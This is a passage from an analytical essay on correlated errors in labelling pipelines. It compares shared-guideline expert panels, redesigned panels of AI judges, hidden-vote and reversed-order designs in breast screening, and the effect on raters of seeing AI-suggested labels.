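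A small number of gold labels would show which explanation is correct. The two majority votes differ on about 19% of items. If experts labelled 100 of those items, the new pipeline would be right on about 60 under the first explanation and about 12 under the second.

Latent-class methods can still show that a redesign changed the pattern of dependence between workers, but not that an error shared by the whole panel has become rarer. For example, if two workers made nearly the same errors and the redesign made their errors less correlated, the covariance tests described earlier could detect the change, provided most of the panel was independent.

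### When the experts follow the same guideline

An expert panel can produce the same reversal. In the earlier example, a guideline misleads everyone who follows it on 5% of items, and they slip independently on 5% of the rest. Suppose the organisation now gives its raters varied instructions, so they no longer make the shared mistake but still slip independently on 5% of all items. The experts who supply the gold labels still use the old guideline.

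| | Old: true | Old: measured | New: true | New: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate of each rater | 9.8% | 4.8% | 5.0% | 9.5% |
| Phi | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Majority of five wrong | 5.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.1% |

The new raters correctly label nearly all the items that the guideline is wrong about, but the experts follow the guideline and mark those labels as errors. The gold labels therefore make the redesign seem to have doubled the error rate and created a strong correlation where there was none. Adding more experts who use the same guideline would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

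Such a panel can still measure how consistently raters apply the guideline, and it can detect a reduction in errors that the experts don't share, such as those from copying between workers. To test for errors caused by the guideline, an organisation needs experts who are told only what the labels are for. If it can afford two panels, it could give the guideline to just one and compare the pipelines against each panel. A redesign that looks good against one panel and bad against the other has probably changed how raters handle the guideline, and the organisation could then examine the items on which the panels differ.

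A prompt template that every AI judge uses causes the same difficulty. As Sunkavalli warned, comparing the judges with one another can't isolate the template's effect. To find out whether its template causes shared errors, an organisation has to change the template and score the results against an outside reference.

### Redesigned panels of AI judges

Kohli tested several designs in this way, running the same nine judges on the same 1,000 items with the same gold labels.

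| Design | Mean phi | Effective number of raters | Panel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% |
| Reworded prompt | 0.39 | 2.17 | 72.5% |
| Answer options in reverse order | 0.40 | 2.15 | 72.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.46 | 1.94 | 69.2% |
| More randomness in the answers | 0.39 | 2.17 | 71.8% |

None of these changes made the errors more independent. Asking the judges to reason step by step made them more correlated, and the 95% interval for the effective number with that prompt (1.85 to 2.04) doesn't overlap with the interval for the original prompt (2.07 to 2.31). Kohli attributes this to shared reasoning amplifying shared errors, which is plausible, but the experiment didn't examine the reasoning itself.

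Kohli also tried a panel with only the best judge from each of the seven model families, which was equivalent to 1.93 independent raters. Smaller panels are usually worth a little less than the full nine, so I compare this with the average for all possible panels of seven from the same judges, which was 2.09. Picking the best judge from each family therefore gave a less independent panel than picking seven at random would on average. Kohli's explanation is that the best judges tend to fail on the same hard items.

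These are good tests because nothing changed between the runs except the design. But all nine judges received the same prompt in each run. Kohli didn't try giving different judges different prompts, which might decorrelate their errors more. The reworded prompts also kept the same task, so the judges could still share a misunderstanding of "contradiction".

A more radical way to try to reduce shared errors is to use a different kind of judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares language models, which reason before they answer, with two "decision models", which write no text and return only a probability for each permitted answer. When three language models judged the items on which one decision model, Jev, was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of their verdicts repeated Jev's answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

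The conclusion stayed the same whether the language models judged one criterion at a time or a whole set at once, when they reasoned for longer, and when the researchers replaced them with more expensive models from the same companies. The researchers also simulated a pipeline that keeps the decision model's confident verdicts and sends the remaining cases to a language model. Even with the best possible confidence cut-off, chosen using the human labels, the pipeline beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The paper measures repeated errors instead of phi, and some of the human labels may be wrong, but the result gives little reason to expect a new type of model to make independent errors.

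### Hidden votes and reversed order in breast screening

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms for signs of cancer, and if they disagree about recalling her for more tests, a third reader or a group decides. This is a labelling pipeline with a good gold standard, at least for the women who have a biopsy.

*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2014) describes a randomised test of a decorrelating design. Two readers each examine mammograms in batches of 30 to 50 women, normally in the same order. If they tire towards the end of a batch, both will be least alert for the same women. In the trial, software reversed the order for one reader in half of the batches. In the other batches, both readers worked forwards or both worked backwards, so a reader who noticed that a batch was reversed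 couldn't tell which trial group it belonged to.

The plan treated disagreement between readers as an early sign of success. If one reader was fresh when the other was tired, they should disagree more often, and the extra disagreements should lead to more cancers found. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, reported the results for 1.19 million women:

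| | Opposite order | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and disagreement moved slightly in the wrong direction. With a trial this large, reversing the order can't have had more than a tiny effect on disagreement. Most likely, tiredness late in a batch was not causing many shared errors, so the design had few to remove.

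The trial didn't report error correlation, and for missed cancers it would have been hard to measure. If neither reader recalls a woman, she has no biopsy, so a shared miss is discovered only if she develops symptoms later. The plan was to count such cancers over the following three years, but some would have started growing after the screening.

Some centres in the trial hid the first reader's decision from the second reader, and others didn't. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two. When the first reader recalled a woman, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if the first decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible. When the first reader did not recall her, hiding the decision made almost no difference. So second readers seem to have sometimes been influenced by seeing a decision to recall, but not by seeing a decision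 against it.

Cooper and colleagues didn't calculate error correlation, but their counts let us calculate it for false alarms. If we count every recall that led to no cancer diagnosis as an error, phi between the two readers was about 0.56 when decisions were hidden and 0.62 when they were visible. Hiding decisions was therefore associated with only a small drop in correlation. Presumably some healthy breasts look suspicious to any trained reader.

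The labels were slightly better with hidden votes: 22.1% of recalled women had cancer, compared with 20.6% when votes were visible, and the share of cancers found did not clearly differ. But the centres weren't randomised, and first readers also recalled fewer women where second readers couldn't see their decisions (5.09% versus 5.35%). Since first readers have no earlier vote to copy, the centres probably differed in other ways. The results were similar within six centres that used both methods.

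An organisation that runs such a test should also record whether the votes stayed hidden. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that British reporting systems allow second readers to unblind themselves.

The benefit of independence also depends on how the pipeline combines votes. Cooper and colleagues describe a Dutch study of a programme that recalled a woman if either reader wanted to. Hiding the first reader's vote from the second raised the share of cancers found from 75.5% to 83.1%, but also raised false alarms from 2.2% to 2.6% of women. More independent readers disagree more, and under that rule every disagreement becomes a recall. The English centres get a third opinion on disagreements, which can filter out the false alarms.

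### Showing people an AI's answer

Many pipelines now show human raters a label suggested by an AI model, so the raters all share a possible source of error. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such suggestions with 410 online workers, who marked which themes appeared in quotes from community conversations, mostly about health and vaccines. Five workers labelled each quote. Some workers saw suggestions from GPT-4 and others saw none.

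Without suggestions, a majority of workers chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87%, depending on how the page displayed them. One theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 quotes to 19.

The study measured overlap with the AI, not error correlation, and it had no expert labels to show whether the AI's suggestions caused or corrected workers' mistakes. It does show the danger of building gold labels from the work of people who have seen AI suggestions. GPT-4's F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly added labels and has a maximum of 1, was 0.47 against the unassisted workers' labels and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. A redesign tested against the assisted workers' labels would look good if it brought raters closer to GPT-4.

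The study also shows that ordinary quality checks can miss a large shift in workers' labels. The researchers mixed in test questions on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier workers had agreed. Workers failed 11.6% of these, and seeing suggestions did not significantly change that rate, though it greatly changed their other labels. Questions that nearly everyone gets right can catch careless workers but are poor gold items for measuring shared errors.

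Agreement is an equally weak basis for choosing a design. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators first checked an AI's labels for emotions in 40 pieces of text, then labelled text without seeing the AI's labels. Their agreement was only slightly lower without the AI's labels, and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. That may have been a sensible way to save time, but the comparison couldn't show whether the annotators had begun to share the AI's mistakes, because sharing them would have raised agreement.

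*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. It uses ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, and the true answers are known. In one design, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the other, a person and the AI answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they differ. The paper simulates the second design by combining the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI advice.

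Keeping the answers separate made decisions more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Not all of this gain comes from independence, because the separate design needed a second person on 22% to 49% of cases and the advice design never did.

Berger and colleagues don't report phi either, but their averages allow a rough estimate. The AI was wrong on 23% of cases. On 13% of all cases it was wrong and the unaided person was right, so both were wrong on about 10%. Unaided people were wrong on about 31% of cases, so phi between their errors and the AI's was about 0.15. Seeing the AI's answer made people 5.5 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and 5.3 points less accurate when it was wrong, which raises phi to about 0.25.

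These figures pool ten different tasks, and pooling alone can create some correlation, so the increase is more trustworthy than either figure. People copying some of the AI's answers would produce such an increase. People's own error rate still fell, from about 31% to 28%, because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

Even the hidden votes were not independent. When the first person and the AI disagreed, the second person was right 71% of the time if the AI was right, but only 47% of the time if the AI was wrong. If the errors had been independent, these two rates would have been equal. Berger and colleagues found the same pattern in every dataset. Hiding the AI's answer stops people from copying it, but some cases are hard for both people and the AI.

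### When discussion beats independence

Talking to another rater should make errors more correlated, yet it can improve the labels. *Working in Pairs* (Ho and Yin, 2018) randomly assigned pairs of online workers to label images of dogs as Siberian huskies or malamutes, either alone or with discussion. In the discussion group, each worker answered independently, then had two minutes to chat with a partner before giving a final answer.

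The majority vote of many independent workers was wrong on about 20% of the images, and adding more workers didn't help. The error rate fell to about 10% when the votes came from workers who had chatted with partners. These workers' first answers were not significantly better than those of people who worked alone, so extra effort before the chat doesn't explain the improvement. The chat logs show workers pointing out features that their partners had missed, such as the shape of the ears.

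The remaining 20% fits the earlier analysis of items that most raters get wrong. Discussion could help with those images by spreading information that only a few people had. It made partners' answers somewhat less independent, but it removed half of the errors that no number of independent votes could fix.

Ho and Yin reported error rates but not how often the errors coincided. They knew the true breed of every dog, so they could have calculated phi within and between pairs. An organisation that judged the two designs only by how independent the errors were might have rejected the better one.

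None of these human experiments tested whether giving raters different instructions makes their errors more independent, though it is one of the cheapest designs to try. Such a test would need gold labels from experts who had not seen any of the instructions.
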